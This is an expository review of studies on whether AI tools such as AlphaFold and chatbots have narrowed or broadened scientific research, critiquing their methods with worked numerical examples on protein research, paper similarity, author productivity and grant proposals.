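Economists have tested how AlphaFold affected biology, and their main result is evidence against crowding. AlphaFold seems a likely cause of crowding because it grew out of a famous problem with a large public dataset and made one kind of question much easier to answer. In a broadcast that New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) carried, Evans spoke of science narrowing "around what it is that these tools can do" and gave the example of AlphaGenome, a later tool from the company that made AlphaFold.

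A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Working out one structure in a laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold2, whose predictions were nearly as accurate as experiments, along with about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later it had released more than 200 million.

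Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated this release as a natural experiment. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures scientists had already solved, but they gave the first detailed picture of unsolved ones. Hill and Stein counted the papers published from 2017 to 2024 on each of 546,646 proteins from a database maintained by expert biologists. About 8% of these proteins had solved structures. They left out papers that reported structures because they wanted to know what happened to the rest of protein science.

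Hill and Stein compared growth rates because solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers on average before the release. Paper counts for the two groups had followed similar trends until 2020. After the release, the ratio of papers on unsolved proteins to papers on solved ones rose by 16 to 25%, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that covered several proteins. By 2024 the rise was 35 to 40%.

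Hill and Stein describe one case in detail. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found a protein on zebrafish eggs, called Bouncer, that was essential for fertilisation, but her team did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose structure had not been solved and which had no known role in reproduction. The team guessed that Tmem81 joined two other sperm proteins to form a complex that Bouncer could recognise, and experiments supported the idea. Hill and Stein call this kind of help a "floodlight" effect, the opposite of looking only under the lamp post.

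To test whether AlphaFold was responsible, Hill and Stein looked at who cited it. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did. But only about 2% of all protein papers cited them, so either many users did not cite AlphaFold or something else contributed to the rise. The rise also shrank to between 7% and 17% when Hill and Stein counted a protein as solved if a loosely similar one had a known structure.

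The effect on the whole field was smaller than the percentages suggest. A 20% rise in work on unsolved proteins would raise their share of all papers by only about four percentage points, because the average solved protein had so many more papers. Hill and Stein also looked at early drug research, counting tests of whether candidate drugs bind to particular proteins. They found no significant move towards unsolved proteins, though the estimates were imprecise and companies keep much of this work private. They suggest that biologists may first need to learn what these proteins do.

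A second study, using different data, also found that biological research had broadened. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined papers that drew on structural knowledge. By 2025, the share studying genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. Work on human genes that an earlier model had identified as understudied rose by 29% relative to 2020. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) also linked AlphaFold2 to novel protein structures, and suggested that tools which map a large space of possibilities may make exploring it less risky.

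Sun and colleagues offer a rule for when AI will have this effect. Let z be how far a project lies from existing knowledge. Then compare the chance of success with AI, h_post, to the chance without it, h_pre:

r(z) = h_post(z) / h_pre(z)

If r rises with distance, AI pushes researchers outwards. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on a familiar protein from 60% to 66% and on an obscure one from 10% to 20%. The obscure protein is still riskier, but its chance has doubled, while the familiar one's has risen by only a tenth. If AI instead raised the chances to 90% and 11%, more people would choose the familiar protein. Sun and colleagues place AlphaFold2 among the tools that push researchers outwards because it learned general regularities of protein folding and does not need a close relative with a known structure.

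### Did the experiments themselves spread out?

The evidence on laboratory work to solve protein structures is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that the share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year and stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. The change was concentrated among papers that cited AlphaFold and among proteins whose structures it predicted with confidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic and that other AI tools appeared at about the same time.

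Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For each of 530,495 proteins, they measured how much of the protein AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence, then compared laboratory activity before and after the release. For proteins predicted entirely with high confidence, scientists deposited 41% more structures in the public archive, and further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. Scientists did not solve more proteins for the first time, and the ones they solved tended to be more similar to proteins they already understood. Laboratories produced more structures of proteins in new positions or attached to other molecules, but fewer with entirely new folds.

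Much of this extra work is valuable because it covers what AlphaFold2 cannot predict well. But Mohnen and Gans point out that no single laboratory has reason to consider how its choice of proteins affects later AI systems. The structure of a protein unlike those already studied would help train the next system, yet the laboratory that solves it gets little of that benefit. If every laboratory chooses more familiar proteins, later systems will learn from richer data about a narrower range of proteins.

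This is a serious reply to the claim that AlphaFold2 widened research, but it applies mainly to work on structures. Hill and Stein's central result is about research on what proteins do, which can spread to neglected proteins even while the scientists who solve structures keep to more familiar ones. Their data on structures also fit poorly with a strong shift towards familiar proteins. The average confidence of AlphaFold2's predictions for the proteins that laboratories solved fell by about one point on a 100-point scale, when a rush towards well-predicted proteins should have raised it. They also found that more scientists were using a faster method of solving structures, which starts from a similar known shape, on proteins with no similar solved relative. AlphaFold's predictions could now provide the starting shape.

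AlphaFold is still an unusual example. DeepMind gave away predictions for almost every known protein, so researchers studying obscure proteins could use them without first collecting a large dataset. A hospital that trains a model on its own patient records has no such help with a rare disease. And a biologist who moves from a famous protein to an obscure one widens protein science, but does not move to a subject with little data, such as the origin of life.

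The *Nature* study could also miss this kind of widening, or even attribute it to research done without AI. If a biologist looked up a predicted structure and studied a neglected protein, but did not mention AI in the title or abstract, the paper would count as "without AI". If there are many such papers, AlphaFold has broadened the comparison group and so made the AI-augmented papers look narrower.

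## Does AI cause the narrowing, or is it drawn to crowded topics?

Hao and colleagues found that AI-augmented papers were closer together than other papers, with a gap of 4.63%. AI may lead scientists to topics they would otherwise have left alone, or it may have spread fastest among scientists whose work was already close together (a selection effect). Either could produce the gap, but AI could have narrowed science only in the first case, and only if the AI work replaced other work.

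### Adding papers and replacing them

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, ten on each of 100 topics. AI then lets scientists in the field write another 100 a year, all on five of those topics. Those five now account for 14% of the field's papers instead of 5%, but no topic gets fewer papers than before.

Now suppose the scientists write the 100 AI papers instead of 100 ordinary ones, and cut back evenly on every topic. The 95 topics without AI drop from ten papers to nine, but the field still covers all 100 topics. A topic would disappear only if one or two people had been keeping it going and they left.

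Hao and colleagues could not tell these cases apart by comparing equal batches of papers. Their measure would be a poor guide even with before-and-after data, because extra papers can reduce knowledge extent just by moving the average position. If three papers lie at 0 on a line and one lies at 10, the average is 2.5 and the knowledge extent is 7.5. Adding two papers at 10 moves the average to 5 and reduces the knowledge extent to 5, although the papers still range from 0 to 10. Counting the topics on which anyone publishes, or the people working on each, would be a better way to detect displacement.

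### How many papers use AI

AI can't have displaced much if few papers use it. The 0.75% in the *Nature* study is an average over 45 years, and recent shares are higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than the year before and 6.8% of the total. The online summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), puts the share below 1% in 2010.

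"AI-related" can include papers that discuss AI without using it. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) tried to separate papers that use AI from those that only discuss it. It covered about 228 million works from OpenAlex, published between 1960 and 2024 in every field. A language model copied out the sentences in each abstract that described the methods, then judged whether any of those methods was AI. In a check against 911 abstracts labelled by people, the model found 96% of those the people agreed used AI, and 83% of its AI labels were correct.

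By this count, AI papers made up 4.4% of the life sciences works that reported a method in 2024, 3.8% of those in the health sciences and 10.7% of those in the physical sciences and engineering (including computer science). Only about half of all works report a method, so AI papers' shares of everything published are roughly half as large.

Abstracts also often omit the use of AI. When Castro-Torres and colleagues ran a similar procedure on 347,522 full articles from the journal *PLOS One*, they found AI in 7.6% of them, compared with 2.1% when they used only the abstracts. They think the higher figure overstates AI use in science generally, because the journal favours quantitative work. But the gap suggests that the *Nature* study, which also relied on titles and abstracts, has a fair number of AI users in its comparison group.

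The accuracy check in the *Nature* study could not have shown how many AI papers the classifier missed. Hao and colleagues describe their 1,320 test papers as a random sample, but they cannot have drawn them from the database purely at random. For one group of 60 medical papers from before 2015, the classifier's F1-score was 0.978. An imperfect score that high requires at least 22 correctly identified AI papers, and 60 papers drawn at random would usually contain one or none. The team must have included many more AI papers than a random draw would. That is a sensible way to check the papers the classifier flagged, but a weak way to estimate how many it missed. If half the test papers were unflagged, each missed AI paper among them would represent about 62,000 in the full set.

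For most of the period since 1980, papers that openly used AI were too rare to have displaced much other research, but by 2025 they could have displaced more. If every AI-related paper that Stanford HAI counted that year had replaced a paper on another topic, about 7% of the year's natural-science papers would otherwise have been on other topics.

### Evidence that researchers have moved

The best evidence of displacement comes from computer science, which the *Nature* study left out. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the study of 7.2 million papers that Evans co-wrote, also tracked 3.7 million authors. For each year, it assigned each author to the field where most of their papers fell (AI, systems or theory), and it counted any change of field as a move.

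Of 918,862 moves, 53.81% ended in AI. Even if every other move had been out of AI, arrivals would have exceeded departures by about 70,000. The people most likely to move were mid-career researchers with above-average output, who were leaving the subjects they were known for.

So people did leave other subjects for AI, but it is less clear that those subjects shrank. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, so the share of everything else fell from 60% to under 45%. But if total output grew by much more than a third in those eight years, the number of papers outside AI grew too.

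Lu and colleagues also have the before-and-after comparison that the *Nature* study lacks. They took the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the keywords were distributed each year. The coefficient was about level from 1990 until 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. But as with the five topics in the example, a few keywords can take a larger share even if researchers use the others no less than before.

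Their data on new terms come closer to showing a loss. They counted a noun as a new idea if it had never been established before and then appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. Outside AI, the rate of new ideas fell below its pre-2012 level, while AI's lead widened with each breakthrough. Nouns are a rough measure of ideas, but this pattern is what one would expect if people who would have developed new ideas outside AI had left those fields.

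These results do not carry over easily to the natural sciences. A computer scientist who moves into AI has changed subject, but a chemist who starts using AI may keep studying the same molecules. In biology, studies of AlphaFold2's effects are the closest thing to a before-and-after test, and they mostly found that protein research spread out.

### Any shared method might bring papers together

AI-augmented papers share a family of methods, and that alone might make them narrower. Similarly, people who use electron microscopes study things small enough to need one, but this doesn't show that microscopes narrow science.

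The effect would not have to be large. Papers differ in both subject and method, and both kinds of difference add to the squared distances between them on the map. Shortening the distances by 4.63% reduces the squared distances by

1 − (1 − 0.0463)² ≈ 0.09

So if differences in method accounted for about 9% of the spread among ordinary papers, a group of papers that all used the same method would show the whole gap even if its subjects were just as varied. This is only a rough guide, because knowledge extent depends on the farthest paper, not a typical one, and AI-augmented papers use many different AI methods.

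A fair control would be a set of papers from the same disciplines and years that share some other method, such as mass spectrometry. Hao and colleagues had a similar set in their "nano" papers, but they compared these with other papers only on citations. They could also have measured the nano papers' knowledge extent with the embeddings they already had. If that extent were also about 5% smaller, the narrowing would not be specific to AI. If it matched the extent of a random batch of papers, the result for AI would be much more convincing.

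Castro-Torres and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They sorted 143 million works by whether they reported AI methods, other methods or none, and calculated the share of each group's work that fell into its five most common topics. In most fields, this share was about 20 percentage points higher for AI papers. Papers that reported other methods were no more concentrated than papers that reported none.

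This confirms the clustering with a different classifier and a different measure, and it rules out the idea that reporting any method at all makes a group of papers narrow. But "other methods" covers everything from interviews to chemical analysis, so the comparison does not test what happens when papers share a single method. The researchers could have tested this by measuring how concentrated the papers reporting linear models were, but they did not. They had already used a list of 153 terms to identify papers that report linear models, the statistical family that includes ordinary regression. Between a third and a half of AI papers did, compared with about a quarter of papers using other methods.

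Part of the 20-point gap may also arise because some of OpenAlex's topic labels are about AI itself. Hao and colleagues list "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" among the most prominent topics of AI papers in medicine. A label like this can put a paper on finding tumours in scans and one on finding fractures in the same topic because both use image recognition.

AI papers are also more recent on average than non-AI papers, and papers from the same few years tend to address the same concerns. Castro-Torres and colleagues did not adjust their topic figures for year of publication. The main comparison in the *Nature* study also pools all 45 years, but the team found the same contraction among papers published since 2023, where the two groups are nearly the same age. Publication dates are therefore unlikely to explain the *Nature* result.

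There is some evidence that methods other than AI also draw researchers to the same topics. Lu and colleagues report that in computer science, each breakthrough was followed by a burst of new ideas and then a decline. Structural biology, they report, went through the same cycle after AlphaFold and after cryo-electron microscopy, which uses electrons to image frozen molecules. If cryo-electron microscopy can set off this cycle, crowding may follow any breakthrough and have little to do with AI's need for data.

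### Prolific authors are likelier to count as AI users

Selection is easier to demonstrate in the career results. Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had ever published an AI-augmented paper as an AI user. This favours people who publish a lot, even if AI does nothing for them. If 0.75% of papers used AI and chance decided which ones, a person with n papers would have at least one AI paper with probability

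1 − (1 − 0.0075)ⁿ

That is 4% for someone with 5 papers and 31% for someone with 50.

If 900 of 1,000 scientists with equally long careers had written 5 papers each and the other 100 had written 50 each, about 33 of the first group and 31 of the second would count as AI users. The AI users would average 27 papers and everyone else about 8, a ratio of 3.2. AI has no effect on anyone in this example, yet the ratio is slightly higher than the 3.02 in the *Nature* study.

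Real AI use isn't random, since people who use AI once tend to use it again. Fewer prolific authors will therefore have a single AI paper by luck, and the distortion should be smaller than in the example. But a threefold gap alone is not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive.

The leadership results may have a similar problem. A scientist who becomes a project leader usually stays in research and publishes more, and so has more chances to write an AI paper. The team does not specify in the Methods section whether it counted only AI papers from before the promotion. If it also counted later ones, some scientists may be counted as AI users because they became leaders.

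Hao and colleagues restricted the comparison to people who had published for years without a break. This removed only part of the problem, because such people also differ greatly in how much they publish.

Matching scientists on their early careers is a much better reply, and it reduced the advantage in output to 9.61%. The gap in citations also opened in the third year, when one group began using AI. An effect of AI would produce this pattern, but so would a move to a better-equipped laboratory in the same year.

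Even the matched comparison has a flaw, because the control group includes only people who never used AI. Prolific people have more chances to use it, so this rule tends to remove them from the control group. Suppose that, among scientists with similar early records, half go on to write 10 papers and half write 30, and that using AI doesn't change this. Those who took up AI in their third year would average 20. If each later paper has a 0.75% chance of using AI, the people who never use it average 19.2, and the AI users look 4% more productive. If the chance is 2%, they look 11% more productive, which is more than the team found. Comparing the AI users with everyone who had not used AI by the third year, including those who used it later, would avoid this bias.

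After adjusting for year, language and type of publication, Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that AI papers in almost every field were more likely than others to be cited at least once within three years. But journals retracted AI papers at a higher rate in every field of the social sciences and humanities, and in all but one of the health sciences. In dentistry, the rates were 0.92 per 1,000 for AI papers and 0.44 per 1,000 for papers using other methods. In education, the rate for AI papers was about 12 per 1,000. Most fields in the physical sciences and engineering, where many researchers develop AI methods themselves, showed no such pattern in retractions.

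The gap in retractions remained among papers with at least one citation, so having more people read AI papers and notice mistakes doesn't fully explain it. Castro-Torres and colleagues call the citation premium "unwarranted", which is too strong. Even in education, almost 99% of AI papers had not been retracted, and the retraction of a few doesn't show that the rest deserved fewer citations. Still, the retractions make the extra citations weaker evidence that AI improves research.

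### Topics with data are not always popular ones

Hao and colleagues write that AI has concentrated research around popular topics, but their supplement gives this little support. There, they find that AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's citations or funding, and conclude that researchers use AI on influential and obscure topics alike.

A topic can be crowded without being influential, though, if thousands of people work on it but the average paper gets few citations. The supplement does not compare AI use with the number of people or papers in a topic, so whether AI is drawn to crowded topics in the ordinary sense remains untested.

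The team checked whether AI research forms a separate cluster and concluded that it does not, because AI papers receive more citations from papers without AI than from other AI papers. But papers without AI outnumber AI papers by about 132 to one, so they would supply most of these citations even if AI researchers strongly preferred to cite one another. The supplement describes no correction for this.

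Data was the only factor that mattered. The correlation between AI use and how often a topic's papers mention data rose to 0.43 in the generative era. Squaring it shows that mentions of data statistically account for only about 18% of the variation in AI use between topics, up from 6% in the machine learning era.

The data score may also be partly circular. The team measured a topic's influence using only its papers without AI, but they describe the data score as covering all its papers, and AI papers are especially likely to mention datasets. Imagine two topics with equally good data, in which 10% of ordinary papers and 60% of AI papers use the word "dataset". If the first topic has no AI papers, it scores 10%. If a fifth of the papers in the second use AI, it scores 20% and looks twice as rich in data. This could also help explain why the correlation strengthened over time, since AI papers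 became more common. Scoring topics by their papers from before AI arrived would solve the problem.

The lamp-post explanation has another problem. If AI papers were close together because data had drawn them to the same topics, the gap should have largely disappeared among topics with similar amounts of data. But it remained, as it did when the team held other factors constant. This is what one would expect if AI papers lie close together because they share methods and vocabulary, or if AI leads scientists to similar questions within every topic. It fits less well with the idea that the narrowing comes from the choice of topic.

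### How to separate cause from selection

OpenAlex already contains enough data for a better test. Researchers could compare all the scientists in a sub-field who first used AI in a given year with a group who had similar records but had not used it by then. They would pool everything each group published in the five years before and after, including papers without AI, remove the AI terms from the abstracts, and measure how spread out each group's work was.

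Suppose the AI users' spread fell from 100 to 92 and the other group's from 100 to 97. Both groups started out equally broad, so the difference of 5 could not come from AI users having already been closer together. Because the figures include the AI users' other papers, they would also reflect any work these scientists gave up. Repeating the comparison with scientists who took up mass spectrometry would show whether any new method has the same effect.

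Scientists choose when to start using AI, and some may start because they have already decided to move to a crowded topic. Ruling that out requires assigning access to AI at random. A funder that gets more requests for computing time or AI specialists than it can meet could hold a lottery among qualified applicants, then compare the later work of winners and losers. The AlphaFold2 studies come closest so far, because biologists did not choose when it was released, but those studies cover only one unusual tool.

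A lottery among individual scientists would miss the effects on everyone else. When AI users crowd into a topic, other scientists may leave it for neglected ones, and the field as a whole could end up just as broad. To detect this, a study would have to give the tool to some sub-fields earlier than others and count the topics that anyone in them still works on. It should also report results for each kind of AI separately. If weaker and stronger AI have opposite effects, as in the models by Gans that Bazzichi and colleagues describe, an average across support vector machines and language models could be near zero even if both effects were large.

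## Have chatbots made papers and proposals more alike?

The *Nature* study reveals little about chatbots, since most of its papers predate ChatGPT and its classifier misses chatbot help with writing when the title and abstract don't mention it. Researchers have to examine the writing itself to find chatbots' effects, and several teams have now done this for papers and grant proposals.

One of the teams compared millions of papers and found little sign that LLMs had made them less varied. Another found that the share of text resembling recent work had tripled. Both findings can be right, because the average distance between papers can stay the same while more papers closely resemble another one.

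### The average distance between papers

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The computer science, mathematics and physics papers came from the preprint server arXiv, and the health and life sciences papers came from PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical research.

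The team reduced each paper to a list of its scientific terms and the share of the total that each term made up. To find the terms, they searched the text for 20.9 million names of Wikipedia pages and sections. They then compared papers two at a time using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of term i in the two papers, and mᵢ is the average of those shares, the distance is

JS = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ))

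This distance is 0 if the two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. Suppose one paper uses "galaxy" and "dust" equally often, and another uses "galaxy" and "gas" equally often. They share half their terms, and the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. In simple cases like this one, papers that share a fraction s of their terms are √(1 − s) apart. Two random papers are typically about 0.98 apart, which corresponds to an overlap of 4%.

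For each discipline and year, Bekkerman and colleagues averaged the distances between 100,000 random pairs of papers. They call this average "topic diversity", and they tested whether its trend changed after 2022.

| Discipline | Change per year up to 2022 (thousandths) | Change per year after 2022 (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
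| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

The similarity of papers in mathematics and physics hardly changed. Computer science papers grew more alike, with the distance between them falling by 0.016 over the decade. If that distance had started at 0.98, their overlap would have risen from 4% to about 7%. But they were already converging in 2015 and have converged more slowly since 2022. The field's enthusiasm for AI as a subject probably explains most of the convergence. "Deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st among the field's most common terms, and "large language models" went from outside the top 1,000 to 21st.

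Judged by all the words they contain, papers in the health and life sciences were an apparent exception, converging more than four times as fast after 2022 as before. The team traced much of this acceleration to the growing share of biomedical papers that include standard statements about licences, data availability and who did what. When they removed 105 such phrases from the lists of terms, the remaining acceleration was too small to be statistically significant.

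The boilerplate explanation is mostly convincing, but the 105 phrases include "statistical analysis", "study design" and "experimental design", which can describe the research itself. Removing them could hide some increase in how similar the methods are. Bekkerman and colleagues think the remaining decline is probably due to boilerplate they missed, a reasonable but untested explanation.

The results are least settled in the health sciences. Even without the boilerplate, the evidence there favoured a faster decline by about seven to one, but this nearly vanished when the team left out 2025. The decline was also statistically significant if they placed the change of trend in 2023 instead of 2022. They attributed this to the time biomedical papers take to appear. But slow publication would also delay any effect of chatbots, so a late decline doesn't rule chatbots out. With only three years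 of data since 2022, the team could not exclude a modest acceleration in the life sciences either.

### Searching for close matches

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, looked for individual passages that resemble earlier ones. They searched CORE, a large collection of open-access research, for papers on eight subjects: astrophysics, bioinformatics, chemistry, climate change, machine learning, medicine, psychology and quantum computing. For each subject and year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the preceding five years. They kept the number of earlier papers fixed because a growing literature would otherwise offer more chances of a match every year.

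They cut each paper into 160-word passages, turned the passages into embeddings, and looked for pairs whose embeddings were very close. A pair counted as a match only if the passages also shared at least six specialised terms. They rejected pairs that shared an author or any run of five identical words, which would exclude most copying and most reuse of a scientist's own text.

From 2015 to 2020, matched passages made up an average of 0.432% of a paper's text. By 2025 the average had roughly tripled to 1.343%, with increases in all eight subjects. A quarter of papers in 2025 had at least one match. In those papers, matches covered about 5% of the text, a share that had changed little, so the average rose because more papers had a match.

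Doron-Arad and Mossel found that one paper cited the other in only 5.3% of the matched pairs. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of matched pairs grew from 290 to 1,310, while the number with a citation rose from 27 to 36. A reader therefore could not find most of these resemblances by following references. The missing citations don't imply misconduct, since two scientists can describe the same standard procedure without having read each other's work.

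Boilerplate is unlikely to explain this result. Doron-Arad and Mossel removed licensing and funding statements and left out roughly the first 15% and last 22% of each paper. When they later had an AI model check the matched passages for scientific content, it rejected only 344 of 10,287. They also repeated the search for three of the subjects using papers from Europe PMC, a separate database. These papers barely overlapped with the first set, and their share of matched text rose from 1.556% to 2.972%.

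The tripling matters more than the figures themselves, which depend on how many earlier papers the team searched and how strict a match they required. The team measured it in papers that ranked highly in searches for particular subjects, which aren't a random sample of science. Any changes in CORE's collection or its ranking over the years could have affected the trend, although the rise persisted when the team adjusted for paper length, search rank and publisher.

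The timing of the rise is the main reason to doubt that chatbots explain all of it. Doron-Arad and Mossel fitted the yearly figures with a line that stays flat and then climbs steadily, and the fit was best when the climb began in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late to affect papers published in 2021 and nearly all of those published in 2022. If the rise had followed the line exactly, 40% of it (two of five yearly steps) would have come before chatbots could have had much influence.

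Doron-Arad and Mossel note that the largest increase coincided with the spread of LLM-assisted writing, so the early share may be smaller than 40%. They suggest that online access and pressure to write in a familiar way were already making papers more alike, and that LLMs sped this up. Their data fit that account, but they did not measure LLM use in individual papers. A direct test would be to check whether matches are more common among papers that show signs of LLM writing, as they should be if chatbots caused much of the later rise.

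### How both results can hold

A set of 1,000 papers contains 499,500 pairs, since each paper can pair with 999 others. Suppose the average distance between them is 0.98. Now suppose that 100 of the papers turn out to be 50 pairs of near-duplicates, each pair only 0.3 apart. A search for close matches would find that the share of papers with a near-duplicate had gone from nothing to 10%. But the average distance would fall by only

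50 × (0.98 − 0.3) / 499,500 ≈ 0.00007

which is less than a twentieth of the yearly change in computer science before 2023. Even if every one of the 1,000 papers had a near-duplicate, the average would drop only from 0.98 to about 0.9793.

The effect is weaker still in a large field. If each of 100,000 papers had one near-duplicate among the others, there would be 50,000 such pairs out of about 5 billion. A random sample of 100,000 pairs, the number Bekkerman and colleagues drew, would contain about one of them, so their method cannot detect this kind of repetition even when it is common.

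Doron-Arad and Mossel's own data show the same thing. When they compared random passages from different bioinformatics papers, very close pairs were rare and did not become steadily more common. In the main search, a typical subject and year produced about 117 matches out of as many as 5.8 billion possible pairs of passages, which is too few to show up unless someone searches for them.

A search for close matches can also miss changes that an average would reveal. If every computer scientist began writing about deep learning, papers would move closer together on average, but a paper on translating speech and one on recognising tumours might still share no passages. Knowledge extent, the *Nature* study's measure, would miss near-duplicates too, because it depends only on the paper farthest from the centre.

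Bekkerman and colleagues' results are good evidence against a broad collapse in the range of subjects, and Doron-Arad and Mossel's are good evidence that more papers contain passages like those in recent work. Both can be true, because papers can cover as wide a range of subjects as before while scientists increasingly explain background or describe procedures much as others have.

### What changes when scientists use LLMs

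Trends across all papers don't distinguish scientists who use chatbots from those who don't. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell them apart in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN).

To detect LLM writing, the team had one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewritten versions. The method treats new text as a mixture of the two:

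observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × LLM frequency

Here α is the share of sentences that an LLM has modified. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new set of abstracts, α is 10%. The actual method combines evidence from many words and uses the α that makes the whole text most probable. It will miss LLM text that someone has edited heavily, and it covers only abstracts.

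Kusumegi and colleagues followed authors before and after their first abstract with clear signs of LLM use, and compared them with similar authors who showed none. After adoption, output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89.3% on bioRxiv. This makes sense if LLMs mainly help people write in English.

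These gains probably overstate the effect of LLMs. An author can count as an adopter only from the month of a new preprint, so the adoption date will tend to fall at the start of a productive period. Prolific authors are also more likely to count as adopters, just as they were more likely to count as AI users in the *Nature* study. The team acknowledges that the adoption date may depend on productivity and does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

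LLMs have also made good writing a less reliable sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words. Preprints with more complex abstracts were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely to if they were LLM-assisted. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

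Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if reviewers can no longer tell from the prose how much care went into a piece of work, they may rely more on the reputations of the authors and their universities. That could narrow science even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's ideas, because scientists from less famous institutions would find it harder to get unusual work published.

The team's results on reading suggest the opposite. In February 2023, Microsoft added an LLM-based chat service to its search engine, Bing, while Google at first offered nothing similar to most of its users. The team had records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers, including which search engine each visitor came from. After the change, visitors from Bing opened books 26.3% more often relative to visitors from Google, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations.

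Authors' reference lists changed in similar ways after they began using LLMs. The authors became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were 0.379 years newer and had 2.34% less citation impact. These results count against many people's expectation that LLMs would keep recommending the same famous papers. The differences are small, though, and the data end before AI research tools that search the literature on their own came into wide use.

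Kusumegi and colleagues say that LLM users draw on a more diverse body of knowledge, but their measures support this only in part. In his study of journals moving online, Evans treated a shift towards recent work as a sign of narrowing, so citing newer work is hardly a sign of breadth here. The results on books and less-cited papers are better evidence, but they only describe what each scientist reads. If a chatbot recommended the same obscure book to a thousand people, each would read more widely, but the group's reading would become more alike. Comparing how many different works equally large groups of LLM users and non-users cite would show whether this is happening.

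### Grant proposals that resemble funded work

Scientists write grant proposals before they do the research, so if proposals become more alike, that could affect which studies take place. Rejected proposals are normally confidential, but for *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained about 5,700 proposals from two large American universities, including unsuccessful and pending ones. These had been submitted to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, or the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. The team also studied about 131,000 awards that the two agencies had made public.

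They estimated LLM use from the wording of abstracts, as Kusumegi and colleagues had. From 2023 on, the abstracts fell into two groups. By their estimate, LLMs had modified almost none of the sentences in one group and around 10 to 15% in the other.

The team measured how distinctive a proposal was by its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, using the same kind of embeddings as the *Nature* study. They then ranked each year's proposals on a scale of 0 to 100. They also compared proposals by the same scientist, so the results don't just reflect which scientists use chatbots.

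Proposals and awards with more signs of LLM use were less distinctive at both NSF and NIH. Moving from low use (the 25th percentile) to high use (the 75th) was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. This is equivalent to an award moving from the 50th percentile for distinctiveness to the 45th or 46th. The shift is modest, but it would matter if most scientists made it.

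| | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | About 4 points lower | About 5 points lower |
| Chance that a proposal wins funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No clear difference |
| Papers from the funded project so far | About 5% more | No clear difference |
| Papers in the top 5% for citations | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The table compares high LLM use with low use. At the NIH, proposals with more LLM use won funding more often. The funded projects also led to more papers, but not clearly to more highly cited papers. The grants began in 2023 or 2024, so the team could count papers for only one or two years, and important results may take longer to appear.

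In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian suggests that NIH reviewers may reward safe projects that promise several papers, and that LLMs help scientists write such proposals. This would fit the argument that the reward system is at fault, but the team describes it as speculation. NSF proposals with more LLM use were also less distinctive but did no better, so resembling earlier awards cannot be enough to win funding.

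Qian and colleagues tested whether the similarity lies in the ideas or only in the prose. They had an LLM rewrite 6,000 abstracts per agency from 2021, then measured how far the rewritten versions were from the grants funded in 2020. The rewritten abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals. Because rewriting by an LLM didn't make the abstracts look more ordinary by this measure, the team concludes that the similarity is probably in the ideas.

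The test leaves a gap, because nobody was writing grants with ChatGPT in 2020. A 2025 proposal is compared with 2024 grants, many of which were also written with LLM help, so they might look alike partly because both contain LLM prose. This effect may be small, since the rewriting test suggests that style has little influence on the embeddings. Qian and colleagues could measure the effect by rewriting the abstracts from both years before comparing them.

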